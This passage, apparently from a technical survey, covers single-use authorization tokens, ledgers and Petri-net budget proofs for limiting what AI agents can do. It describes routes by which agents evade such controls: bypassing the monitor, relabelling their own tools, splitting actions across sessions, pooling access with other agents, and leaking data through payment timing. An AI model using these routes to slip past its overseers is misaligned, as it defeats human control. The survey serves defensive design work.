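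The authorizer's device also sends the custodian a key that it needs to decrypt the stored secret, so someone who steals a copy of the custodian's storage can't use the secrets in it. This partly answers the objection that single-use schemes just move a standing permission from the agent to the issuer. As long as the custodian erases the key after each use, it can't act on its own between approvals. But someone who takes over the running custodian during an operation can still read the secrets.

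Each grant also specifies an expiry time and a number of uses, from one to infinity. Yu and colleagues prove that the custodian never exceeds the limits the authorizer signed, a property called Use Boundedness. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the custodian's record of random numbers and grants. It also assumes that *o* includes every detail that matters and that the authorizer's device displays it accurately.

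In a test on one machine, a complete call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 more than a direct call. The test used a simulated authorizer, so these figures exclude the time a person would take to read and approve the request.

### How the designs compare

Xu and colleagues tested several designs on 282 scripted workflows that contained four kinds of failure. Three of the designs, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, check whether an action is authorized but don't count how many times an agent uses the authorization. The table gives the share of failures each design let through.

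| Design | Unauthorised first action | Altered details | Fresh token for the same approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger of approvals alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorization check plus CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
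| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the zeros and hundreds in the table follow directly from what each design records, so the table is more useful for seeing which failures a design covers than for judging how well it would work in practice. A ledger alone let through every unauthorised first action, because it counts the uses of an approval without checking whether the approval should have been given.

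SUDP's 100% needs a qualification because the protocol requires a new signature for every grant, so a second payment goes out only if the authorizer signs again. Xu and colleagues apparently treated the original confirmation as covering the second grant, which would be realistic if the authorizer were a program that signs whenever it finds an earlier approval. A person who saw the same invoice twice might refuse, or might mistake it for the first request and approve it.

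Xu and colleagues built a variant of CapLease, called Server Ledger, to find out which part of CapLease provides its protection. CapLease gives the program that carries out the action a signed document describing the approval. Server Ledger gives it only a reference to the record and keeps everything else on the server. The two offered the same protection. The protection therefore comes from the record, and a "single-use token" that several machines accept is in effect a database entry. Sending the signed document lets other components inspect what the principal approved, but it doesn't make the approval harder to reuse.

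Xu and colleagues also tested CapLease 12,000 times by killing and restarting the process at twelve different points. With an idempotent service, they found no excess admissions or duplicate effects. Another 7,896 tests, with budgets of one, two, five and ten uses, produced no violations. All the legitimate uses went through, so CapLease did not achieve these results by refusing everything. A complete pass through the three states took 0.92 milliseconds on average, compared with 156 milliseconds for the 2011 file system, but the two tests measured different operations and the file system ran on a 7,200 RPM hard drive.

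### Failures outside the ledger

Many services don't recognise repeated requests. Xu and colleagues ran a control test with such a service. When a crash came after the action but before the receipt, the action took effect twice, although the ledger correctly showed one admitted use. If the company's bank runs such a service, the company has to choose between retrying, which risks paying twice, and stopping, which risks not paying at all. If the purpose is to limit what an agent can do, stopping is safer, because somebody can check the bank statement before trying again.

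The ledger also has to recognise when two requests are the same. An agent might write an amount as "500" in one request and "500.00" in the next, or format the payee's account number differently. Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent pairs that the system missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs, and the system never mistook different actions for the same one. That is a good result for accidental variation, but an agent trying to get a second payment could search for the remaining gaps.

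Wrong labels did much more damage. CapLease relies on a trusted description of each tool, which includes whether the tool changes anything or only reads. Xu and colleagues introduced one kind of error at a time into 9,584 security tests:

| Error in the trusted information | Unsafe executions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Tool that changes things marked as read-only | 97.1% |
| Outside content treated as coming from the user | 94.1% |
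| Organisation's policy left out | 1.5% |

In most of the cases with a false read-only label, the call bypassed the authorization check, so the ledger's accuracy made no difference. A cryptographic signature on the label doesn't help if whoever wrote the label got it wrong. An agent must therefore not be able to write or edit the descriptions of its own tools, because relabelling one tool could give it more power than any number of tokens.

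Software can't safely infer the labels from a tool's name or description either. When Xu and colleagues put 27 high-risk tools inside generic-looking wrappers, the methods that relied on names or descriptions let all 27 through. Signed descriptions, written correctly by people, caught all 27 and still allowed 47 harmless tools to work.

An agent that doesn't know why the system refused a call may abandon a legitimate task. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 at first. They completed 37 with structured feedback about the refusal, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan. Xu and colleagues found no unsafe effects with any form of feedback in a smaller set of 35 tasks, though explanations could in principle help a hostile agent look for a way around the rules.

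### PACE and the unfinished call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs, when the exact arguments are available and the system can still stop the call. It turns the user's authenticated request into a capability with limits on purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry and delegation. Text the model writes can't create or widen a capability. PACE also tracks which earlier data may have influenced the call.

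On eight security benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but in a smaller study of PACE's components, scores on one benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

The version that Li and colleagues tested doesn't include single-use tokens, which appear only in the specification of a stronger protocol for systems that span several machines. So none of this is evidence about single use. The tested version can even release a call that exceeds its budget if the tool's description classes the effects as reversible and confined to the system.

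In that protocol, the program that makes the call uses up a token in one indivisible step and saves a record to permanent storage before it sends anything. If the program crashes and the record is missing, nothing was sent, and the system can cancel the attempt. If the record exists but there is no reply, the system marks the outcome as unknown. A new attempt then gets a new identifier but keeps the old attempt's key, so that the receiving service can recognise the repeat. Li and colleagues state that this provides "one-shot token use, not exactly-once delivery without adapter support". Both this protocol and CapLease identify an attempt separately from its intended effect, and both need the receiving service's help to prevent a second effect.

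### Enforcement without an online ledger

Some designs try to make a token impossible to copy, so that nobody has to look it up. CHERI, a processor design, prevents programs from forging capabilities for memory, but *PoisonCap* (2026) explains that programs can copy them freely without registering the copies anywhere. In *Capstone*, Yu, Watt and colleagues (2023) add linear capabilities, which guarantee that only one holder at a time can reach a piece of memory. Based on simulations, they estimate a slowdown of less than 50%. The holder can still read the same memory repeatedly, so this doesn't enforce single use, and the protection covers only one machine. One-shot signatures come closer to single use. The signing key is a quantum state, and *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes how signing a message destroys it, while ordinary computers can check the signature.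 Practical use looks distant, because keys in the first construction need on the order of λ¹² qubits, where λ sets the level of security, according to *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025). For a typical λ of 128, that is roughly 10²⁵ qubits before constant factors, though later schemes aim to need far fewer. Even a perfect quantum key wouldn't solve the problem of the lost reply, because the signature is an ordinary string and the bank would still have to avoid acting on it twice. The company would also still need a record of which key it had approved for which invoice, since anyone with a quantum computer can generate new keys.

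## What can be proved about an agent's total permissions

Type checkers and databases can stop an agent from spending the same token twice. An agent might still build up a large stock of tokens by splitting them, exchanging them for other kinds or getting them from other agents. However, a simple condition on the rules for handling tokens limits the whole stock, no matter what the agent tries.

### Tokens and rules

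Suppose the finance department approves five $500 invoices together, and the issuer gives the agent one batch token that covers all of them. The system allows four actions:

1. The agent splits a batch token into five payment tokens.
2. The agent spends a payment token to pay an invoice.
3. The agent hands a payment token to a helper agent.
4. The helper spends a payment token to pay an invoice.

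Every action removes some tokens and may add others. Computer scientists call a system of this kind a Petri net. Petri nets suit anything that manages several separate resources, and Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks (2025), in *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems*, give threads in a program and molecules in a chemical reaction as examples. Let *M*(*p*) be the number of tokens of type *p*. If a rule *r* removes *r*⁻(*p*) of them and adds *r*⁺(*p*), it can run only when *M*(*p*) ≥ *r*⁻(*p*) for every type, and it changes the stock to

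$$M'(p)=M(p)-r^-(p)+r^+(p)$$

The agent's payment tokens count as a different type from the helper's here, so handing one over removes a token of one type and adds a token of the other.

These rules are also formulas in a small fragment of linear logic. Splitting a batch token, for example, is

$$\mathrm{Batch}\multimap \mathrm{Pay}\otimes\mathrm{Pay}\otimes\mathrm{Pay}\otimes\mathrm{Pay}\otimes\mathrm{Pay}$$

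The rules go in the reusable zone Γ and the tokens in the single-use zone Δ. A stock of tokens *N* is then provable in linear logic from a stock *M* exactly when some sequence of actions turns *M* into *N*.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use a Petri net to control AI agents. Their tokens stand for capabilities, approvals and units of budget, and a trusted program checks each tool call against the net before running it. For each condition on an act, the designer decides whether the act spends the token or only tests for it. If the act spends an approval, the approval is gone. If the act only tests for it, the approval goes straight back and works as a standing permission. When each task spends one approval and only a human decision adds one, the number left after any sequence of events is

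$$\text{left}=\text{initial}+\text{approvals given}-\text{tasks executed}$$

The number of unused approvals can't fall below zero, so the agent can never execute more tasks than the number of approvals it started with plus the number people have given it since. Each approval is a token, and tokens can also carry data. If an approval carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that somebody reviewed, the agent can't use it for a different version.

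*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar net, in which each token records the tool, the exact details that matter for security, and the remaining budget. It exempts reusable capabilities and read-only actions from the call limit, so counting arguments like the one above don't apply to them.

### A limit on the whole stock

To limit all the tokens at once, we give each type a positive weight *w*(*p*) and add up the weight of everything in the system:

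$$W(M)=\sum_p w(p)\,M(p)$$

Suppose that no action available to the agent or its helpers increases this total. In other words, for each of their rules, the tokens it adds weigh no more than the tokens it removes:

$$\sum_p w(p)\,r^+(p)\;\le\;\sum_p w(p)\,r^-(p)$$

Then, after any *n* steps,

$$W(M_n)\;\le\;W(M_0)+G_n$$

where *M*₀ is the starting stock and *G*ₙ is the total weight of the tokens that the issuer has granted since then.

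The proof is by induction. Before the first step, both sides equal *W*(*M*₀). Suppose the inequality holds after *n* steps. If the next step is an agent's action, the left side stays the same or falls, and the right side doesn't change. If the issuer grants tokens of weight *g*, both sides rise by *g*. In either case, the inequality still holds after *n* + 1 steps.

In the invoice example, a batch token weighs 5 and a payment token weighs 1. Splitting replaces a weight of 5 with five weights of 1, paying removes a weight of 1, and handing over a token leaves the total unchanged. Suppose the agent splits the batch, pays three invoices and gives one token to its helper:

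| After this step | Batch tokens | Agent's payment tokens | Helper's payment tokens | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent splits the batch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent pays three invoices | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent hands over one token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If an agent with two tokens creates a helper and gives it one, the system still has two tokens. It would still have only two if the agent had a thousand helpers. An agent therefore can't increase the total by creating more agents, although an overseer who counted only the first agent's tokens would think the total had fallen to one.

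The theorem limits the total permissions agents hold, but not how many times they act. A standing permission satisfies the condition because using it removes one token and returns the same token. To limit the number of acts, we need each act to reduce the total. If every payment lowers the weight by at least δ, the number of payments can't exceed (*W*(*M*₀) + *G*ₙ)/δ, since the total never goes below zero. For one batch token and no further grants, the limit is 5/1 = 5 payments.

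Every weight also has to be positive. In Garg and colleagues' logical model of a bank, the sum of all account balances never changes, but any customer can write a cheque for any amount. Cheques have zero weight in that sum, so the number in circulation can grow without limit. An agent could likewise collect unlimited tokens of any type whose weight was zero.

The proof does not depend on the agent's goals or intelligence. *SoK* (2025) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The weight theorem avoids that problem because it is about the rules the monitor enforces. Whatever the agent attempts, the theorem covers every sequence of actions the monitor allows.

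### Sharing a limit among several agents

Several recent designs for delegating work among AI agents use the same kind of reasoning. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets ceilings on six quantities, including irreversible effects and computing cost, and the ceilings can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next. When an agent has several helpers, somebody also has to track their total, because ten helpers with a ceiling of four payments each could make forty.

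*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that what an agent uses itself, plus the budgets of all its helpers, not exceed its own budget. By induction up the tree of agents, the whole group stays within the budget of the agent at the top. A program can check that a plan follows this rule before any model call, in time proportional to the number of agents and links in the plan.

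*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lets branches of work merge as well as split. Suppose two helpers both pass a reviewer a reference to the same payment token. A program that added up the references would credit the reviewer with two payments. Zhu and Wang therefore treat each unit of budget as a distinct item and let branches merge their budgets only if the budgets have no items in common. They also keep separate totals for different resources, such as dollars and paid calls to an online service, so an agent can't use a surplus of one to cover a shortage of another unless someone has authorised an exchange.

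### What happens when agents can copy permissions

Now suppose agents can copy payment tokens. In each round, every agent that holds a token makes a copy for a new helper. Starting from one token, there are 2ⁿ tokens after *n* rounds. After ten rounds there are 1,024, enough to make $512,000 of payments even if each copy works only once. No positive weight *w* satisfies the condition for this rule, because the rule removes one token and adds two, which would require *w* ≥ 2*w*.

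Rules that look harmless individually can also allow copying when combined. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (Geffroy, Leroux and Sutre, 2016) gives a small net in which one rule exchanges a token of a second type for two of a third, and another exchanges a token of the third type for two of the second. Each rule looks like an ordinary split, but using them in turn makes four tokens out of one. No positive weights can satisfy both rules, since *w*₂ ≥ 2*w*₃ and *w*₃ ≥ 2*w*₂ together require *w*₂ ≥ 4*w*₂.

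A computer can find the weights quickly because the conditions on them are linear inequalities. If no positive weights satisfy these conditions, the agents could increase their holdings without limit from at least one starting stock. The stock they actually start with might still be safe, but showing this takes a different argument.

### Can the agent ever get this permission?

An agent can gain power even as the total weight of its tokens falls. Suppose the company lets its agent exchange three unused payment tokens for one token that changes a supplier's bank details. If every token weighs 1, the exchange reduces the total from three to one, but the agent can now redirect all future payments meant for that supplier. An overseer would want to know whether any sequence of allowed actions could give the agent a bank-details token. How hard this is to answer depends on what the rules allow.

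In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether a user or program could ever gain a particular right it lacks. They modeled permissions as an access matrix, a table of the rights each user and program has to each object. A command in the model checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or remove rights and create or destroy users and objects. They proved that the question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system.

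The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user represents one cell of the tape and "owns" the next user, which puts the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is stored as a right that the cell's user has over itself. The machine's current state is stored the same way, at the cell the machine is reading. Each kind of move has its own command, and when the machine runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates a new user. A user gains a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will halt, so no algorithm can decide whether the right will appear.

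Harrison and colleagues also showed that there is a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question from every starting matrix. They didn't think this should discourage people who verify operating systems, because it doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. But a designer who wants an automatic check has to restrict the rules.

One possible restriction is to let each command perform only one operation. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case but considered such systems unrealistic, because even creating a file in Unix takes two operations, one to create it and another to record its owner. They also argued that the problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, which puts it in a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that part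 of this argument wrongly assumed that removing rights or objects never matters, and they supplied a corrected proof.

Another option is to fix the rules once and for all. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a model with four:

- If *x* has a "take" right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has.
- If *x* has a "grant" right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has.
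- Anyone can create a new user or object and have any rights over it.
- Anyone can give up their own rights.

Checking whether a right could spread to a given user takes time proportional to the size of the graph of users, objects and rights, even though users can add to the graph without limit. When everyone in the graph is an active user, the right can spread to a given user if someone who has it is connected to that user by a chain of take or grant links, whichever way the links point. For example, if Alice can grant rights to Bob but can't take any from him, she can create a mailbox, give Bob the right to grant rights to it, and take out whatever rights he puts in.

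This test assumes that everyone cooperates, which is sensible for agents that might collude. Snyder also gives a method for finding the smallest number of users who would have to cooperate.

The take-grant model has no single-use rights, because the original holder keeps a right after someone else takes it. If a company's rules for passing tokens fit the model, an overseer could still use the test by treating tokens as permanent. That only adds to what the agents can do, so a finding that an agent can never get a certain right would still be correct, though a finding that it can might be a false alarm.

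### What counting adds

A Petri net records the number of tokens, so it can represent single use directly. The overseer's question is then whether the agents can ever reach a stock that includes at least one token of a given type. This is a coverability problem, which an algorithm can always solve. An ordinary Petri net can't imitate an endless tape the way an access matrix can, because tokens of one type are interchangeable and a rule can't check that there are none left.

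The answer may take an enormous amount of work, though. As Pilipczuk and colleagues recount, Richard Lipton and Charles Rackoff showed in the 1970s that coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Any algorithm that handles all nets needs an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net in the worst case, and that much memory is also enough. Rackoff's proof puts a limit on how long the shortest route to the target can be, and Künnemann and colleagues (2023), in *Coverability in VASS Revisited*, tightened this limit to match Lipton's lower bound. For a net of size *n* with *d* types of token, the limit is

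$$n^{2^{O(d)}}$$

In the worst case, adding a few types of token increases the computation needed much more than adding rules does. It is even harder to determine whether the agents can reach an exact stock of tokens with nothing left over.

Real systems can be much easier to analyze than the worst case. Geffroy and colleagues tested their program, ICover, on 143 coverability questions that an earlier program had solved. ICover took 5,517 seconds in total, or about 39 seconds per question, while the earlier program took 10,318 seconds. ICover saves time by using simple arithmetic to rule out many stocks before searching for a route to them.

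If no action increases the weight and the issuer's grants have a fixed limit, only finitely many stocks are possible. A program can then try every action from every stock it reaches until it finds the forbidden token or runs out of new stocks. With ten types of token that weigh 1 each and a maximum total of 20, there are

$$\binom{30}{10}=30{,}045{,}015$$

possible stocks, which an ordinary computer can search. The number grows quickly as the limits rise, but the memory required doesn't have to. Esparza, Raskin and Weil-Kennedy (2019), in *Parameterized Analysis of Immediate Observation Petri Nets*, state that coverability is in PSPACE for conservative nets, in which the total weight never changes. In other words, the memory an algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the search may still take exponentially long. A designer can make the invoice example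 conservative by moving spent tokens to a "used" pile instead of deleting them.

The finite search works only if there is a fixed limit on grants. Esparza and colleagues show that if the question covers every possible starting stock of tokens, it is as hard to answer for conservative nets as for Petri nets in general. An overseer who asks whether the agent is safe "however many tokens we give it" therefore can't rely on the finite search.

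Gu and Zhu use a finite search to decide which actions to refuse. Their method starts with all the stocks the system could reach and deletes the forbidden ones. It then deletes any stock that could lead to a deleted one through an event the monitor can't prevent, such as a tool's result or a human decision. It also deletes stocks from which the task could never finish, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. While the system runs, the monitor refuses any action that leads to a deleted stock.

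This method was applied to an agent that releases software. If an incident freezes all releases after a rollout has begun, the monitor can't stop the new version from going live. The search showed that no single-step rollout is safe, even with every approval in place. Splitting the rollout into two phases solves the problem because the monitor can refuse the second phase.

### What the theorem assumes

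The weight theorem is about a list of rules. It applies to a real system only under four assumptions:

1. Every act passes through the monitor. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, an agent calls the deployment service directly from a command shell, so the monitor's count of approvals no longer limits it.
2. Nobody can forge a token or alter the record of who holds what.
3. The issuer is sound, meaning that it grants only what the principal has approved. The theorem adds everything the issuer grants to the limit, so a careless issuer can raise the limit as high as an agent likes.
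4. The rules describe all the effects of each act. Gu and Zhu give the example of a monitor that treats a call to delete the production database as a call to delete a test copy.

The fourth assumption can fail even when every rule satisfies the weight condition. Suppose the issuer has approved two payments, and a coordinator gives one token each to workers A and B, as in Zhu and Wang's main example. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply never arrives, so the coordinator decides that A has crashed and gives A's token to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through. The company has now made three payments with approval for two.

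In the model, the refund just moves a token from a "pending" pile to an "available" pile, and the total weight doesn't rise. But the rule for refunds leaves out the payment that may still go through. Like CapLease, Zhu and Wang's system doesn't free a token just because a reply is missing. It keeps the token in quarantine until it receives authenticated evidence of what happened, or writes the token off for good. At every moment,

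$$\begin{aligned}\text{issued}={}&\text{available}+\text{in transit}+\text{reserved}\\&+\text{quarantined}+\text{committed}+\text{forfeited}\end{aligned}$$

where reserved tokens are set aside for acts that haven't begun, and committed ones have paid for acts that the system has confirmed. Zhu and Wang's guarantee excludes anything an agent does outside the monitored gateway, including through covert channels or with credentials of its own.

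A company can test the other assumptions by attacking its own system. It can try to reach the bank without going through the monitor, forge a token, or trick the issuer into approving a fake invoice. Testing whether the rules are complete is harder, because somebody has to think of an effect before they can look for it. Gu and Zhu require the net to record every fact that safety depends on, but a proof can't show that the designer left one out. For example, if the designer doesn't list a leaked credential among the forbidden outcomes, the proof of safety will still succeed.

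The list of effects also has to cover services that the company doesn't control. If the supplier changes what paying customers get, as in the earlier example of the administrator account, the rule "remove one payment token and add nothing" is no longer accurate, but the proof based on it will still pass every check.

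## How one permitted act can leave lasting power

Suppose the company gives its agent a single-use token to open a customer account with a new supplier. The token disappears once the agent opens the account, but the account remains, and anyone with its login can order goods on credit. This turns a limited permission into lasting power without breaking any rule about tokens.

The main objection to single-use authority is conversion, in which an agent turns one permitted act into lasting power. This is possible because the proposal limits how many times an agent acts but not what follows from each act. An agent can create something that lasts, learn something, get others to act for it, or pass on information through channels that the permission system doesn't track. Designers can partly fix each of these problems.

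### Acts with lasting effects

The weight theorem limits the total weight of all tokens as long as no rule lets the agents increase it. An account breaks this condition. We can add it to the token model with one rule for opening the account and one for ordering from it:

$$\mathrm{Setup}\multimap\mathrm{Account}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Account}\multimap\mathrm{Account}\otimes\mathrm{Order}$$

Opening the account causes no trouble if the account weighs no more than the setup token. But the ordering rule returns the account and adds a token for one order, so it requires

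$$w_{\mathrm{Account}}\;\ge\;w_{\mathrm{Account}}+w_{\mathrm{Order}}$$

No positive weight for an order satisfies this condition. If the agent draws *n* order tokens from the account, its stock weighs *w*(Account) + *n* · *w*(Order), which grows without limit as *n* increases, even though each token works only once.

The account is on the supplier's computers, so the company's monitor may not detect it. In that case the monitor's records show a spent setup token and a total weight of zero. The supplier has in effect become a second issuer. The theorem would hold if we counted the supplier's grants along with the issuer's, but the supplier could then make the limit as high as it chose.

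An agent can sign a single contract that may oblige the company to pay money every month. Similarly, a program the agent schedules can keep running after the agent has used its last authorization token.

The best fix is for the principal to own whatever the agent creates. The supplier sends the account's login to the issuer, and the agent gets an order token only when the principal approves an order. In the model, a grant from the issuer replaces the ordering rule, so the weight limit holds again.

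When a task requires the agent to use the account freely for a while, the company can provide access that ends with the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a method that Redell published in 1974. The company creates a forwarder, a small program that passes the agent's requests on to the account, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. The agent never has direct access to the account. If it shares its access with another agent, that agent also gets only the forwarder, and both lose access when the company turns it off. Miller and Shapiro add that whatever is behind the forwarder must not give its users direct access to itself. An account whose users can create logins for other people would fail this condition.

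The company also has to decide when to turn the forwarder off. Bucci argues in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that access should end when the reason for it ends, and treats an expiry date as a practical approximation. By that standard, an agent that pays its invoice on Monday should lose its login then, even if the login was set to expire on Friday. Bucci calls credentials that still work after the job is finished "ghost execution".

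Ownership and expiry don't undo what has already happened to outsiders. The company can close the account, but it still owes money for the goods, and it can't cancel a contract just because the task is over. A designer might therefore class acts by how long their effects last and require stricter approval for the longest-lasting ones. *Bounded Agents* comes close to this with a score for each act *a*:

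$$I(a)=w_\rho\,\rho(a)+w_\beta\,\mathrm{Bl}(a)+w_\sigma\,\mathrm{Se}(a)$$

Here ρ measures how irreversible the act is, Bl measures how much it could affect, and Se measures how sensitive the data are. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights set their relative importance. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent needs a single-use approval for that exact act.

To identify acts that leave an agent with lasting power, it would be better to record who can use an act's result, and for how long, than whether the act can be reversed. Deleting a file may be irreversible, but it gives the agent no new access. If the agent opens an account, it may be able to use that account until somebody closes it, even though closing it is easy.

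Zhu and Cai distinguish six things that an agent system can carry forward: a conversation, an unfinished task, memories, learned procedures, changes to its surroundings, and credentials. Single-use permissions directly limit only the credentials. A procedure the agent has saved as code, for example, would still be there for its next task.

Any classification also has to be right about what each act does. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized? (2026)* proves that the new skills and tools an agent picks up after a user has authorised it can't push its effects past a ceiling set by the user. The proof distinguishes the effects an agent requests from those that occur. Like the weight theorem, it depends on a complete description of what each act does.

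### What the agent remembers

A token for reading a document once limits how often the agent opens the document, but not how long it remembers the contents. The text may remain in the agent's working context or its notes, where the agent can consult it repeatedly and copy it for others. In the notation of linear logic, the rule is

$$\mathrm{Read}\multimap\;!\,\mathrm{Fact}$$

where "!" marks something that the agent can copy and reuse freely. A single-use permission has become permanent knowledge.

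Permission to read a document once is most dangerous when the document contains a password, because the agent can keep using the password afterward. Other knowledge gives power less directly. An agent might learn the lowest price a supplier will accept, or which manager approves requests without reading them.

One fix is to keep the text away from the agent, as TACIT's wrapper for classified data does. Another is to show the agent less. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free. The assistant needs to know which times are free, but not why the user is busy at the others. If the system removes the reasons before the assistant sees the calendar, the assistant can't remember or reveal them. But it also can't use them to help the user, for instance by offering to move a lunch but not a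 job interview.

A company can also keep a running total of what an agent discloses, much as a budget tracks spending. Pandey and colleagues tested this on a calendar task in which the system allowed each individual disclosure but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. They ran the model Qwen3-30B 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
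|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the task's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up everything disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The guard that kept a running total also let through all 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The running total works here because someone could set a limit on disclosure in advance. Setting such a limit is harder for knowledge whose value depends on what else the agent knows.

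None of these repairs removes the information an agent has gained. The company can erase the agent's context and notes after each task, but only from systems it controls. If the agent has emailed a fact to someone outside the company, the company can't erase that person's copy.

### Acting through others

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get someone else who has it to use it. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that the principle of least privilege overlooks two ways this can happen. In gatekeeping, an agent that cannot open a confidential file, for example, may still be able to approve another agent's request to open it. In composition, what an agent can bring about depends partly on the permissions of the agents it can influence.

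Parisel represents influence as a network. Agent *U* may influence agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the network manageable, Parisel includes a link only if the two agents' permissions reach far enough across the organisation. The distance between two actions is

$$d(a,b)=F\cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where *D* is the depth, in the organisation's chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, the smallest unit containing both Finance and Engineering is at depth 1, so two highly sensitive resources in these departments are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. That is just enough for a link at the threshold Parisel chose.

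If *A*(*V*) is the set of actions that *V* may perform, an agent's "effective autonomy" is

$$\mathcal{E}(U)=\bigcup_{V\ \text{reachable from}\ U}A(V)$$

This includes *U*'s own actions. It is a worst-case estimate of authority because it assumes that an agent can make the agents it influences, directly or through others, do anything they may do.

Parisel then checks the network for three dangerous patterns: an agent that can influence another agent whose access it can also approve, an agent that can influence whoever approves its own access, and a chain of influence between parts of the organisation that are supposed to stay separate. In one example, a requesting agent writes evidence that a deciding agent reads before releasing what the requester wants. The actions within each agent's reach are at most 0.22 apart, well below the limit of 0.5, so both agents look harmless individually. Parisel's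 method flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

The invoice agent could be in the same position if the finance clerk relies on its summaries when approving payments. Parisel's model covers only agents, so applying it to a clerk is an inference.

The model also doesn't represent time, so it can't show that an agent has used up a permission. It treats reading a file and deleting it as equally distant from everything else. Parisel gives no numerical limit on what a coalition could do, and tests the method only on an invented company. The method is therefore better suited to finding agents that a designer should separate than to proving that a group is safe.

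Agents can also pool small pieces of access. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling (2026)*, one agent contributes the number 12, another 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The weight theorem doesn't rule this out, because if each half weighs 1 and the full code weighs 2, joining them leaves the total weight unchanged. An overseer could ask whether any agent can ever obtain the code, but would get the right answer only if the list of rules included the joining step.

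*AuthorityLens (2026)* measures pooling by finding, for each outcome, the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. If one agent drafts payments and another must approve them, the smallest group that can make a payment has two members. But if an agent can create a helper with all of its own permissions, either can act alone, so the helper duplicates the agent's authority without dividing it. *AuthorityLens* also reports that adding a reviewer model to Google's Gemini agent left the system's overall authority unchanged but divided it among more participants. This result might overstate the protection if the reviewer and the agent tend to make the same mistakes.

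The main fix is to track all the agents' actions together. *Bounded Agents* describes a system that records the kinds of action a whole chain of agents has taken during a session and refuses any banned combination. For example, the agents may read confidential documents or send email outside the company, but not both. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one banned pair of actions, no sequence the system allows can produce one. The system can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a document, saving a copy and then sending the copy to a colleague.

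The guarantee depends heavily on the list being complete. In 544 tests of data theft, the full list stopped every attempt, but when a single pair was removed, 39.9% succeeded. These tests inserted the attacker's action directly, so the results don't depend on why an agent might attempt it. They are therefore useful evidence about power-seeking agents, although an agent with its own plans could search for combinations that aren't on the list. In a separate test of ordinary work, the protection reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

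The record starts over each session. Of 24 attack variants aimed at forbidden outcomes, the only one that succeeded split its actions between sessions. Keeping the record forever would prevent this, but then an agent that had once read a confidential document could never again send email outside the company. And no company can keep a complete record of what other companies' agents do, or of what its own employees do after reading an agent's advice.

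### Confinement and side channels

Agents may also communicate in ways that no permission covers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the classic account. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and divided the possible leaks into three groups:

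- **Storage channels:** the program writes to a file that its owner can read.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program has to send its owner a bill, and it encodes data in the bill.
- **Covert channels:** the program varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program detects the changes in speed.

For the invoice agent, the payment itself is a legitimate channel. Suppose the token fixes the payee and the amount but lets the agent choose the minute of the day. With 1,440 minutes to choose from, the timing of a payment can carry up to log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits of information. In general, if an agent performs *k* acts and has *n* options each time, its choices can carry at most

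$$k\log_2 n\ \text{bits}$$

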